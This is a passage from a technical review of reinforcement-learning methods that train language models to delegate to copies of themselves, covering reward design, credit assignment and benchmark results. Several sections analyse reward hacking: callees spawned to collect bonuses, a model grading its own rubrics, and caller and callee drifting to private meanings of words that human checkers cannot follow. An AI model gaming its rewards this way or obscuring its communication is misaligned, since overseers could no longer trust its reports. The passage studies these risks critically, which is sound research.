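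Training began with imitation of examples that GPT-4o had written. GPT-4o mostly used the same two patterns of forks and joins, so the researchers drew other patterns at random and asked it to follow them. Reinforcement learning came next, with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{FE} & \text{if the caller makes a format error} \\ R_A + \lambda R_\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_\eta = \frac{\min(\eta/c,\; \tau)}{\tau}$$

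$R_{FE}$ is a fixed penalty for mistakes such as joining a callee that doesn't exist, and $R_A$ measures accuracy. The last term rewards parallel work, where $\eta$ is the average number of active callees, $c$ is the number of instances allowed, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $c = 4$ and $\tau = 0.5$, an average of one active callee earns half the bonus, and an average of two or more earns all of it.

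Starting pointless callees is easier than solving the problem, and the limit $\tau$ reduces the incentive to do so. The Kimi Team addressed the same risk by lowering its bonus to zero during training. AsyncThink keeps its bonus, so a useless callee can still add to the reward until the average reaches the limit.

In the harder version of Countdown that Chi and colleagues used, the model had to find four different solutions. AsyncThink, which had 4 billion parameters and one callee at a time, found all four in 89.0% of cases, compared with 68.6% and 70.5% for the two baselines. One of these reasoned in a single text, and the other combined two independent attempts. On competition mathematics, AsyncThink mainly saved time:

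| Method | AIME-24 accuracy | AIME-24 latency | AMC-23 accuracy | AMC-23 latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, up to 2,000 tokens | 35.3% | 2,048 | 67.0% | 2,001 |
| Vote over four attempts, up to 2,000 tokens each | 38.7% | 2,048 | 72.8% | 2,031 |
| AsyncThink | 38.7% | 1,468 | 73.3% | 1,460 |

AsyncThink had 28% lower latency than the vote on both tests, with the same accuracy on one and half a point more on the other. Latency was counted in tokens rather than measured in time, and it leaves out delays in the software that runs the model.

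Chi and colleagues also removed parts of the training. Without the bonus for parallel work, accuracy on Countdown fell from 89.0% to 85.3% and latency rose from 4,525 to 6,251, so the bonus did more than increase the number of callees. Without the imitation stage, accuracy fell to 64.8%, and the model made calls but never learned to run several instances at once. Without reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems.

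AsyncThink's way of delegating carried over to a new task. After training on Countdown alone, it solved 89.4% of small Sudoku puzzles, compared with 84.2% for two combined attempts and 65.7% for a single attempt.

### What each callee can see

Although all three methods train caller and callee with the same weights, they differ in what a callee has to work from.

| Method | What the callee sees | What the caller gets back |
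|---|---|---|
| Context-Folding | The main context up to the call, plus the request | A message describing the outcome |
| Adaptive Parallel Reasoning | Only the message passed to it | A solution, or nothing |
| AsyncThink | General instructions plus the request | The callee's answer |

A folded branch inherits the caller's whole prefix, which includes the original question, the caller's reasoning so far and the returns from earlier branches. The software can reuse its earlier computation on this text, and the caller doesn't have to repeat background in each request. But the branch isn't isolated, because text outside the request also influences the callee.

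The inherited text could also affect how the caller learns to write requests. A branch can follow the request "check the second candidate" because it can see the list of candidates. A callee in Pan and colleagues' system or AsyncThink would probably fail with that request because it lacks the list, and the outcome reward would discourage the caller from writing it. Isolation during training therefore encourages complete requests, even though the reward doesn't measure completeness directly, but it doesn't encourage the caller to write them in ordinary language.

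Training the callee also brings back the credit assignment problem that frozen callees avoid. AsyncThink gives every token of the caller and its callees the same advantage, and FoldGRPO's penalties correct this for only a few recognisable mistakes. None of the three groups reports a run with frozen callees, so their results don't show whether the benefit of training the callees outweighed the added noise in credit assignment.

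## Training every call in a recursive tree

In Context-Folding and AsyncThink, callees could not make calls of their own, and their reward depended mostly on whether the whole task succeeded. Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), the method Gandhi and colleagues used on the role-playing transcripts, lets callees start further callees and rewards every instance for its own piece of work.

### One model at every node

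The model works by writing Python, as in an RLM, and has a function called `launch_subagent` that starts a new instance with the same weights. The callee can return a number, a list or any other Python object. The function is asynchronous, so a caller can start several callees and wait for all of them together:

```
results = await asyncio.gather(
    launch_subagent({"plank": 6}, 20),
    launch_subagent({"rope": 3}, 15))
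```

This example (with invented item names) is from TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game that Gandhi and colleagues built. One callee has 20 steps to make six planks, and another has 15 steps to make three ropes. If the ropes required planks, the caller would wait for the first callee before starting the second.

Gandhi and colleagues limit the depth of the tree and the number of steps each instance can take. Neither limit caps the number of callees, since one line of code can start dozens.

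| Setting | Crafting game | Transcripts | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 4 billion | 30 billion | 4 billion |
| Maximum depth in training | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Steps per instance in training | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Who judges a callee | A program | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| Bonus for successful callees, $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the crafting game, callees share the caller's inventory, so they aren't isolated. One callee could use up an ingredient that another needs, and neither request would show the conflict. The scratch pad in the neural programmer-interpreter had the same weakness.

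### A reward for each instance

Let $X$ be the task an instance receives, $\tau_X$ its attempt and $C(X)$ the set of callees it starts directly. The score $\tilde{s}$, between 0 and 1, measures success at a task. The reward is

$$R(X, \tau_X) = \tilde{s}(X, \tau_X) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{|C(X)|} \sum_{c \in C(X)} \tilde{s}(c, \tau_c)$$

The first term rewards the instance for doing its own task. The second adds $\lambda$ times the success rate of the instances it called, or zero if it called none. Gandhi and colleagues used this bonus only on the transcripts, to get delegation started. In the other two settings, the untrained model already delegated enough.

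Training aims to raise the average reward at every depth:

$$J(\theta) = \bar{R}_0(\theta) + \bar{R}_1(\theta) + \dots + \bar{R}_D(\theta)$$

Here $\bar{R}_d$ is the average reward of attempts at depth $d$, and $D$ is the maximum depth. Only the tasks at depth 0 come from the training set, and the model creates all the others. Subtasks are often easier than the task they came from, so the model produces practice problems at several levels of difficulty.

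To compute advantages, the trainer samples $G$ trees for the same original task. The baseline for tree $g$ is the mean root reward of the other trees, and every instance in tree $g$ uses it:

$$A(\tau) = R(\tau) - b_g, \qquad b_g = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_G - r_g}{G-1}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the reward of one attempt in tree $g$, and $r_g$ is the reward of that tree's root.

A baseline computed from other callees given the same request would be less noisy, but different trees rarely contain the same request. The root baseline is still unbiased, because $b_g$ doesn't depend on what happens in tree $g$.

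Callees can greatly outnumber roots, so the trainer also weights each attempt by the number of attempts at its depth. If the batch contains $N_d$ attempts at depth $d$, each of them gets the weight

$$w_d = \frac{\alpha}{N_d}$$

where $\alpha$ is the total number of attempts divided by the number of depths that occur. Every depth then has the same total weight. The update is the sum of $w_d\, A(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ over all attempts, before the usual limits on how far one update can go.

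### Four trees

Suppose $\lambda = 0.4$ and the trainer samples four trees for one task. Three of the roots start four callees each, and these callees are leaves because they make no further calls.

| Tree | Root | Successful callees | Root reward | Baseline | Root advantage | Successful leaf | Failed leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds | 3 of 4 | 1.3 | 0.40 | +0.90 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
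| 2 | Succeeds | None started | 1.0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | | |
| 3 | Fails | 2 of 4 | 0.2 | 0.77 | −0.57 | +0.23 | −0.77 |
| 4 | Fails | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.83 | −0.83 | | −0.83 |

Root 1's reward is $1 + 0.4 \times 3/4 = 1.3$ and its baseline is $(1.0 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.4$, so its advantage is 0.9. A leaf in tree 1 gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its advantage is 0.6 or −0.4.

There are 4 attempts at depth 0 and 12 at depth 1, so $\alpha = 16/2 = 8$. Each root gets a weight of $8/4 = 2$ and each leaf a weight of $8/12 = 2/3$. The weights reduce the leaves' share of the update from three quarters to half.

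A shared reward would penalise the two successful leaves in tree 3 and reinforce the failed leaf in tree 1. RAO reinforces the two successful leaves and penalises the failed one. It can also learn when every root fails, a case in which GRPO provides no learning signal. With $\lambda = 0$ and four failed roots, the baseline is 0 and each successful callee has an advantage of 1.

When there is a bonus, the root baseline can give even a successful leaf a negative advantage. If the other three roots and all their callees succeed, the baseline is 1.4. A leaf's reward is at most 1, so its advantage is at most −0.4. A failed leaf gets −1.4, so training still favours success on average, but the gradient estimate is noisier than necessary.

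Depth weights can also magnify chance results. If a batch had 1,000 callees at depth 1 and only two at depth 2, each of those two would count as much as 500 callees at depth 1.

The update also omits part of the gradient of $J(\theta)$. A caller's requests determine which subtasks its callees receive, so the exact gradient would credit the caller for how those subtasks turn out. RAO's update trains an attempt's tokens only on that attempt's own reward. With $\lambda = 0$, the caller therefore learns to write better requests only if they help it complete its own task.

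### Starting callees for the bonus

The bonus uses the success rate of callees because counting successes would encourage runaway spawning, in which a model raises its reward by starting more callees. With a count, root 1 would earn $1 + 0.4 \times 3 = 2.2$. A root that failed its task but started 20 callees on trivial jobs would earn 8, while a root that solved the task alone would earn 1. Averaging limits the bonus to 0.4 for any number of callees.

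Averaging doesn't remove the incentive to delegate needlessly. A caller earns the full 0.4 bonus if it makes one trivial request that succeeds, or if it hands the entire task to a single callee that solves it. If its callees always succeed, a caller that solves 60% of its tasks earns as much as a lone model that solves all of them. Averaging may also discourage useful but risky requests, because a callee that fails lowers the bonus.

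In web research there is no bonus, but needless calls are still possible because the reward doesn't penalize calls, steps or tokens. Gandhi and colleagues therefore instruct the judge, GPT-5-mini, to fail a callee for wasteful delegation even if its answer is right. Examples include repeatedly passing on nearly the same goal and trying to start callees beyond the depth limit.

### Results in the crafting game

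Each crafting task gives the model a set of ingredients and a target item. The model must first craft some of the target's ingredients, so the recipes form a tree with 2 to 3 levels in easy tasks, 4 to 6 in medium ones and 7 to 9 in hard ones. Gandhi and colleagues trained only on medium tasks. They ran the experiment once with an 8,000-token context window in both training and testing, and once with 40,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in testing.

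| Difficulty | Lone model, 8K | Delegating model, 8K | Lone model, 256K | Delegating model, 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Medium | 17% | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| Hard | 0% | 88% | 20% | 88% |
| All | 24% | 95% | 73% | 96% |

The small window prevented the lone model from solving any hard task, but made almost no difference to the delegating model. The large window of 256,000 tokens was enough for every task, but the lone model still solved only 20% of the hard ones. Even with 25 attempts at each, it solved only 48% at least once.

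One likely reason is that hard tasks required the lone model to run for longer than it had in training. Training limited it to 200 steps per attempt, but it took an average of 252 steps on the hard tasks that both models solved. The delegating model took 694 steps on those tasks, but these were spread over many instances, each with a short job like the ones in training. This fits Yang and colleagues' explanation of why recursion generalises.

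Delegation also saved time on the harder tasks, since 84% of calls ran in parallel with others. On tasks that both models solved, the delegating model took 73 seconds on hard tasks, compared with 180 for the other model, and 21 seconds on medium ones, compared with 38. On easy tasks it was slower, at 8.8 seconds compared with 6.6.

The savings in tokens depend on how one counts them. A model working in a single context processes its whole history at every step, so the total number of tokens it processes grows with the square of the number of steps. Over 250 steps, it processes earlier steps $250 \times 249/2 = 31{,}125$ times in total. Ten instances with 25 steps each together do so $10 \times 25 \times 24/2 = 3{,}000$ times. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that giving two parts of a task separate contexts never increases the number of tokens processed if only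 one earlier result links them and the whole course of the work is known in advance.

On hard tasks, the lone model used 8.6 million tokens and the delegating model 1.2 million. But software can store the computation for text already processed and reuse it. With perfect reuse, the lone model had about 1,000 new tokens to read and 26,000 to write, while the delegating model had about 188,000 to read and 72,000 to write. The price of reused text determines which model is cheaper.

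A separate group, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), repeated the crafting experiment in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with RAO and averaged the results of three runs. The trained model solved 70.3% of hard tasks and 68.9% of all tasks, which included a still harder level. The untrained model solved 26.4% of all tasks when it could delegate and 23.1% when it couldn't, so being able to delegate helped little without training.

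The best lone model that Lyu and colleagues trained solved 33.1% of tasks overall and none of the hard ones. This comparison is less informative because they allowed each agent only 20 steps. If that limit also applied to the lone model, it could not have finished tasks that took Gandhi and colleagues' lone model hundreds of steps. The delegating model got another 20 steps with each agent it called.

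### Results on transcripts and web research

On the role-playing transcripts, the delegating model averaged 0.320 and the lone model 0.203. For this task, Gandhi and colleagues trained on inputs of up to about 60,000 tokens and tested on longer ones too.

| Average input length | Lone model | Delegating model |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 tokens | 0.351 | 0.454 |
| 118,000 tokens | 0.183 | 0.315 |
| 175,000 tokens | 0.129 | 0.249 |

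Both models got worse on longer inputs, and the difference between their scores stayed between 0.10 and 0.13. The delegating model was 14 times slower on questions where both scored above zero, and used about 21 times as many tokens, because it read the transcript while the lone model searched for keywords.

Training partly required callees to read the text, because GPT-5-mini had instructions to fail any callee that relied on keyword search, even if its answer was right. The lone model learned only from the final score. The two setups therefore differed in their rewards as well as in how they worked, and a lone model rewarded for reading might have scored higher than 0.203, at least with a context window large enough for the text.

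This reward may also explain why, between training steps 40 and 80, the root printed the whole transcript and overflowed its context window. A callee given one chunk should print and read it. Because all instances share weights, training may have strengthened this habit in callees and carried it over to the root, where it caused the overflow. The root's failures would then have taught the model to distinguish the root's situation from a callee's. Gandhi and colleagues report this phase but do not test what caused it.

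The web research questions come from DeepDive, a dataset of questions that chain several facts together. One question describes an early dynasty in a historic state in Southeast Asia, its last ruler before a European conquest, and a legend about a woman on a mountain who set conditions for marrying his predecessor. It then asks when the film of the legend came out. The answer is 1962. A model has to identify the state before it can look for the ruler, and the legend before it can look for the film.

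The delegating model answered 20 of 50 test questions correctly (40%), and the lone model answered 12 (24%). With so few questions, the margin of error on this 16-point difference is about 18 points if the two results are treated as independent samples. The improvement could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance, although the delegating model was also ahead during training.

On questions that both models answered, the delegating model took 18 times as long as the lone model (233 seconds versus 13). Only 1.6% of the delegating model's calls ran in parallel with others, because each step depends on the one before.

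### Which parts of the method matter

Gandhi and colleagues tested two parts of RAO by training variants on medium crafting tasks for 100 steps. One variant gave every callee the root's reward instead of its own. Another left out the depth weights. The full method learned fastest and did best. The project's web page, *Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO)*, describes the advantage of separate rewards as substantial.

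These tests took place under the best possible conditions for separate rewards, because a program could check every callee without error. Gandhi and colleagues did not repeat the tests on the transcripts or in web research, where a language model judged the callees and its mistakes would also have affected the rewards.

A later experiment suggests that separate credit can help even when a language model assigns it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained callers and callees together on web research, with one level of calls. A language model labelled each callee's report helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful callee could not receive a negative advantage when the attempt failed, and a harmful callee could not receive a positive advantage when it succeeded. Compared with giving every callee the team's advantage, this raised accuracy on BrowseComp by 2.5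 points and shortened the critical path by 24.5%, although speed was not part of the reward.

Lyu and colleagues object that RAO's callee scores don't measure whether the caller chose the right subtasks, since every callee can succeed at its subtask even when the caller has split the task badly. They instead use learned rubrics and a separate reward for decomposition.

### What the depth of the trees shows

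Gandhi and colleagues conclude that RAO teaches a model when to delegate and how much, mainly because the depth of the trees varies with the task. In the crafting game, successful attempts went deeper when the recipe had more levels, reaching up to ten levels although training stopped at six. On transcripts, nearly all successful attempts used one level of callees. In web research, the maximum depth averaged 2.9 on questions that both models answered and 4 on those that only the delegating model answered.

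Much of this pattern could come from the instructions. In the crafting game, the prompt strongly recommends delegating intermediate items. A lookup function also gives the number of crafting levels below each item, and the instructions suggest a budget of 8 to 10 steps per level. A model that always started a callee for each ingredient that needs crafting would produce trees whose depth matches the recipe, without deciding whether any call was worthwhile. For the transcripts, the prompt tells callees with short chunks not to delegate.

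The web research prompt encourages delegation but gives no threshold, so depth there is better evidence of what the model learned. But the maximum depth was 4, so an average of 4 means that all of those attempts reached the limit. The model may have gone deeper because the questions were harder, or it may have kept delegating until the limit stopped it.

The delegating model seems not to have learned when to work alone. On the questions that both models answered, it took 121 steps and 561,000 tokens, and its trees were nearly three levels deep. The lone model, which was the same size, made no calls and needed about five steps and 20,000 tokens. RAO gave the delegating model no incentive to avoid calls.

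Researchers could directly test whether a trained model has learned when to delegate by stopping it just before it makes a call, continuing once with the call and once without, and comparing the results over many attempts. If it has learned this, its calls should help more than calls made at random points. The test would also show whether a small penalty per call removes useless calls without removing useful ones.

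Much larger models don't seem to have solved this problem either. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) found that some leading models started callees in 12% to 13% of attempts at accounting tasks, and others in up to 89%. The models that delegated most gained almost nothing from the software that let them delegate, and the study attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences. On an engineering task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), two coding agents started no callees when they were free to choose. When the researchers required callees, the result depended on how each agent divided the work.

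How much a task gains from delegation depends on how closely its parts are connected. Yuan and colleagues compared a lone agent with several ways of organising callees, using models that weren't specially trained to delegate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 76.7% of difficult command-line tasks alone and between 67.5% and 71.5% with three existing delegation methods. On everyday assistant tasks, it scored 53.6 alone and 71.8 with a method that starts a callee only where little information has to cross between the parts. Allowing more callees or deeper trees did not reliably help. A trained model might choose better splits, but it can't make closely connected steps independent.

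### Small models, one kind of task each

Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of task, so their results don't show that a model can learn to delegate in general. The crafting game is especially favourable because an intermediate item is a smaller crafting task of the same type, its request is a list of items and numbers, and the recipe already shows where to split. In software development, a caller might need one callee to find a bug, another to repair it and a third to test the repair, and the caller would have to invent each of these jobs. A simple first check of whether delegation carries over would be to train a model on crafting games and test it on the transcripts without further training.

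The models were also small, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. A larger model working alone can keep track of more steps, so it may gain less from callees, as Kimi K3's results on BrowseComp suggest. But it may also write better requests, and so gain more.

The evidence that RAO learns faster has a similar gap. Gandhi and colleagues measured learning speed in training steps, and a step can involve far more computation when each attempt is a tree. On questions that both web research models answered, a tree used 28 times as many tokens as a lone attempt. In the crafting game, a tree used fewer tokens, at least when reused text is counted. Comparing the models with equal computation would show whether recursion reduces the total computation needed for learning or only the number of training steps.

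RAO needs several complete trees for every task before it can compute an advantage. Gandhi and colleagues expect that running whole trees during training may require too much compute for tasks that take many hours. They leave open how to train on parts of a tree so that what the model learns still applies to the whole tree.

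## Rewarding subtasks that the model invented

RAO rewards each callee for completing its request, so training needs a way to judge whether it did. The training set has an answer only to the original question, because the model makes up its requests during the attempt. In the spell-counting example, the answer key gives the total for the episode, not the correct list for each chunk.

Even a perfect judge of completion would not be enough, because a callee can complete a useless subtask. If the caller asks who speaks first in each chunk, every callee can answer correctly without helping to count spells. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately caused this problem in the crafting game, where a program judged the callees without error. They rewarded the caller for the number of successful callees instead of the success rate. The caller started more and more callees on easy, unnecessary jobs, and after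 about 40 training steps its success on the real tasks collapsed. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports another problem that occurred when a language model judged the callees, as in RAO. Training was erratic, and the model being trained settled on simpler strategies that made its overall performance worse.

A judge that knows the answer to the original question can assess whether a subtask was useful as well as whether it was completed. Wu and colleagues used a judge with this answer to label callees' reports. It counted a report as helpful if it ruled out a plausible wrong candidate with evidence, and as neutral if it guessed the right answer without evidence. After training, the judge rated 31.5% of reports helpful, compared with 21.2% when every callee shared the team's advantage. But final accuracy was 73.5%, only one point higher than before reinforcement learning.

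### Criteria written before the work starts

Lyu and colleagues have the model judge its own work. In their method, Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents (SERA), the caller writes each request along with a rubric, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The software freezes the rubric before the callee starts, so the model can't adjust the criteria to fit the result.

When the callee finishes, a separate instance of the same model reads its attempt. It decides whether the callee completed the subtask at all ($g$ is 1 or 0) and gives each criterion $j$ a score $c_j$ between 0 and 1. With weights $w_j$, the callee's score is

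$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j$$

For one chunk of the spell-counting task, an invented rubric might work out as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list has every spell the player casts | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| It leaves out spells the player only considers | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| The spells are in the right order | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

If $g$ is 1, the callee scores 0.8, whereas RAO's judge could only give 0 or 1. If the callee ran out of steps, both $g$ and the score are 0. The baseline is the same as in RAO, so if half of the other trees succeeded, a callee that scores 0.8 has an advantage of +0.3. The root never grades itself, because the environment determines its reward.

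### Training the model to write better criteria

An untrained model often writes criteria that don't correlate with success. Lyu and colleagues did not train the criteria on the task reward, because the same weights write the criteria and do the work, and both could shift towards high scores without real improvement.

They use an outside check instead. At the point where the caller delegates, the software copies the state of the environment and runs the same subtask eight times. A program or an outside language model labels each run a success or a failure, and the model scores all eight against the frozen rubric. Each pair of a success with score $s_+$ and a failure with score $s_-$ then has a loss of

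$$\max(0,\; \delta - s_+ + s_-)$$

where $\delta$ is the margin by which successes should score higher. With a margin of 0.2, a success at 0.8 and a failure at 0.5 cost nothing, but a failure at 0.7 costs 0.1. Criteria so easy that both runs score 1 cost 0.2, so there is no benefit in writing easy ones. The reward for writing the rubric is minus the average loss. If all eight runs succeed or all fail, the trainer skips them.

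The loss only compares runs of the same subtask, so one rubric may give its successes 0.4 and another 0.9. A strict rubric that lowers every possible score by the same amount makes training noisier but doesn't, on average, push the callee towards worse behaviour.

Copying the environment is easy in a text game but would be much harder on the live web, where pages change and some actions can't be undone.

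### Results in the crafting game and a shared kitchen

Lyu and colleagues tested SERA on the crafting game TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a text game they built in which several agents cook dishes in a shared kitchen. The agents may need the same knife or stove, or have to wait for another agent to open a door. A program checks whether all the dishes are finished, but only a language model can judge the subtasks that agents invent.

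| Training | Crafting game | Kitchen | Kitchen, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.93% | 51.93% | 2.95% |
| Self-scoring with untrained criteria | 72.26% | 51.10% | 9.33% |
| Self-scoring with trained criteria | 74.84% | 60.26% | 5.43% |
| Full SERA, with a reward for delegation | 74.31% | 65.07% | 22.86% |

As in the crafting game, being able to delegate helped little in the kitchen without training, raising the model's success by only 3.8 points.

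Lyu and colleagues added a harder level to the crafting game and set tighter limits, including a maximum depth of 3, so RAO's score here can't be compared with the 95% to 96% that Gandhi and colleagues reported. SERA did better than RAO under these limits, for one small model.

In the kitchen, SERA also cut calls to the outside judge from about 148,000 to 36,000, because it uses the judge only to train the criteria. But training took 24 hours instead of 13, partly because of the extra runs of each subtask.

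Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge subtasks makes the model better at solving them, since the same weights do both, but one of their experiments casts doubt on this. When they trained the model to write criteria but kept RAO's pass-or-fail rewards for callees, success rose to 72.5% in the crafting game and fell to 45.6% in the kitchen. If practice in judging were enough, success should have risen in both. A simpler explanation is that trained criteria help because they give callees better rewards.

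The criteria must also give better runs higher scores. A rubric that gives every failure 1 and every success 0 spreads the scores as widely as one that does the reverse. When Lyu and colleagues added a reward for criteria that spread the scores widely in the crafting game, the success rate fell from 74.8% to 65.8%, lower than with no training of the criteria.

### Credit for the leaves beneath a call

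Good criteria measure how well a callee did its job, but not whether the job was worth giving. SERA's reward for delegation is meant to cover this. Let $R$ be the final result of the whole tree $T$, $L(T)$ its leaves, and $L(e)$ the leaves beneath a particular delegation $e$. The words of the request earn

$$r_e = R\,\frac{|L(e)|}{|L(T)|}$$

Lyu and colleagues reason that leaves do the basic work, so a delegation that organises many of them carries much of the solution, while trivial hand-offs score near zero. The formula doesn't always work this way. In each of these trees the task succeeds:

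| Tree | Credit |
|---|---|
| The root splits the task evenly among four callees | 1/4 for each delegation |
| The root starts two callees, and one of them starts three more | 3/4 and 1/4 for the root's delegations |
| The root hands the whole task to one callee | 1 |
| The root does almost everything and gives one callee a trivial job | 1 |
| Each instance passes the whole task on, down to depth 3 | 1 for each of three delegations |

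A lone callee is the only leaf, so it counts as the whole solution even if it does very little. Comparing trees makes this worse. If the trainer sampled only the first and third trees, each useful request in the even split would get an advantage of −0.75, while the request that hands off the whole task would get +0.75.

Lyu and colleagues do not discuss this case. They list the equal weighting of leaves as a limitation and suggest weighting them by importance, but a single leaf would still get all the weight. In web research, RAO's judge failed any callee whose goal nearly repeated its caller's. Doing the same here would stop a caller from handing off its whole task, but not from handing off a trivial job.

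Other parts of the method limit the incentive to hand the whole task to one callee. Only 2 of every 20 updates use this reward, and a single callee with 20 steps would usually fail a hard task, which earns nothing. The incentive should therefore be strongest on tasks that one callee can finish. The results are consistent with this, since adding the reward raised success on the two harder kitchen levels but lowered it from 92.6% to 85.0% on the medium level. Chance or some other cause could also explain that drop, and counting the trees with a single callee would help identify the reason.

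### A fixed list of subtasks

A designer can avoid judging invented subtasks by naming the subtasks in advance. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* for agents that work alone. Their method, RLDS, gives each kind of task a list of four to six subtasks with fixed weights. For ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, the list includes finding the right objects and reasoning about the results.

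The model grades its own attempt from 1 to 5 on each subtask and names the step that decided each outcome. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$ and its grade on subtask $k$ is $g_{i,k}$, that subtask's share is

$$r_{i,k} = R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j}-1)}$$

The shares always add up to $R_i$, so the model can't raise its reward by giving itself higher grades on every subtask. Suppose two attempts both earn 0.4. One finds the right objects (grade 5) but misreads the result (grade 1), and the other does the opposite. GRPO would give both an advantage of zero. RLDS gives the first attempt +0.2 for finding objects and −0.2 for reasoning, and concentrates each amount around the step that the model named.

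Two problems remain. An attempt that earns no reward has none to divide among its steps, so its good steps can't get positive credit. The fixed weights also let the grades affect an attempt's total credit. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, planning a route has a weight of 0.35 and noticing the edges has a weight of 0.10, so the same reward counts for more if the model attributes it to planning.

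RLDS scored 11.5 points higher than GRPO on ScienceWorld and 9.8 higher on FrozenLake, but there was no clear difference on two research tasks. Part of the gain may come from letting the model retry failed attempts and imitate successful retries, which ordinary GRPO doesn't do. Terzolo and colleagues needed several rounds of revision to get each list right, and a fixed list gives no credit for finding a better way to divide the task.

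### Subtasks that the model has already completed

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) lets a model invent subtasks but counts only those the model has just completed. A proposer model explores an environment, proposes a task and then carries it out. Whenever it completes a meaningful part, it declares a subtask, and the software saves the state of the environment. A solver model then attempts the same task without seeing the subtasks. Its reward is 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise the fraction of saved states it reached.

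Rewarding completed subtasks lets the solver learn from groups in which every attempt fails. If failed attempts are equally likely to complete zero, one or two subtasks, four of them get the same reward only 4% of the time ($3 \times (1/3)^4$). If only the final state were rewarded, they would always get the same reward. On AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, subtasks raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 59.7%. The subtasks changed both the tasks that the proposer created and the solver's reward, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

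The proposer also earns a bonus for every subtask it declares, much like the bonus that led Gandhi and colleagues' model to start pointless callees. A filter removes subtasks that repeat the same change in similar words, but not irrelevant ones. Liu and colleagues checked for padding by tracing which of the proposer's actions contributed to the final state. A higher proportion contributed with subtasks than without them, although the average number of declared subtasks rose from 0.8 to 2.3 during training. This is good evidence against large-scale padding in AppWorld. The method needs software that can save and compare states, so it wouldn't work for a subtask such as judging whether a source is reliable.

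### A readable record from a model that judges itself

SERA's rubrics could help with oversight in a way that neither of these methods does. A person reading a request to list spells would also see the caller's criteria for success, written before anyone knew the result. This makes local checking easier, because the person can score the result by the same criteria and compare that score with the model's.

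The scores are less trustworthy. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favour their own outputs even when they score one criterion at a time. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and that removing the rubric didn't weaken this bias. In SERA, the model judges only its own work. A bias that raised all scores equally would do little harm, for the same reason that a strict rubric does little harm. But if the model prefers, say, confident reports, training will make its callees more confident whether or not they are right.

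Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such errors grow. They trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge. Early in training, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. A common error was to accept a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. With a strong judge the rate stayed between 15% and 21%, but judges working without a rubric still preferred the model's answers from before training. The rubrics had rewarded completeness while accuracy and relevance declined.

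SERA has shown no such collapse so far. Success on whole tasks, as measured by programs, went up. Lyu and colleagues also used rubric scores to choose between two attempts at each kitchen subtask. The trained model's choices led to 67.5% success, and those of Kimi K3, a much larger outside model, led to 67.3%. But it is easier to judge whether a dish is cooked than whether a medical answer is complete. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could learn to game its own evaluation, and that the method may be less reliable where outside checks are rarer or noisier.

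A person could apply the frozen criteria to a sample of returns instead of relying on the model's scores. But training rewards criteria for predicting success, whether or not they describe what the caller needs. If careful callees tend to write longer reports, "the report is detailed" could rank successes above failures very well, even though checking it would reveal little about whether any spells were missing.

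## Whether requests and answers keep their ordinary meaning under training

In SERA, one copy of the model writes the criteria and another copy applies them, and no person has to understand either. The same goes for requests and returns. If the copies came to use some words in their own way, the rewards could stay just as high. Anyone who checks a return against the written criteria has to assume that the words have their ordinary meaning.

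### Why the reward is indifferent to English

Suppose a caller with task $x$ writes request $q$ with probability $\pi(q \mid x)$, and a callee that reads $q$ produces result $y$ with probability $\rho(y \mid q)$. The average outcome reward on this task is

$$J = \sum_q \sum_y \pi(q \mid x)\,\rho(y \mid q)\,R(x, y)$$

Now let $\sigma$ be any rule that swaps requests one for one. The caller writes $\sigma(q)$ wherever it used to write $q$, and the callee treats $\sigma(q)$ as it used to treat $q$:

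$$\pi'(\sigma(q) \mid x) = \pi(q \mid x), \qquad \rho'(y \mid \sigma(q)) = \rho(y \mid q)$$

Every term in the sum keeps its value, so $J$ doesn't change. The reward depends on the task and the result, not on the wording. In the spell-counting example, $\sigma$ might swap "spells" and "attacks". The caller then asks for a list of attacks, the callee lists spells, and the total is still right. The same argument applies to what the callee returns.

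Indifference is not a push away from English, however, because a caller that changes its wording alone loses reward. Say the caller uses the swapped wording with probability $a$, and the callee reads requests in the swapped sense with probability $b$. They understand each other with probability

$$S = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = 2b - 1$$

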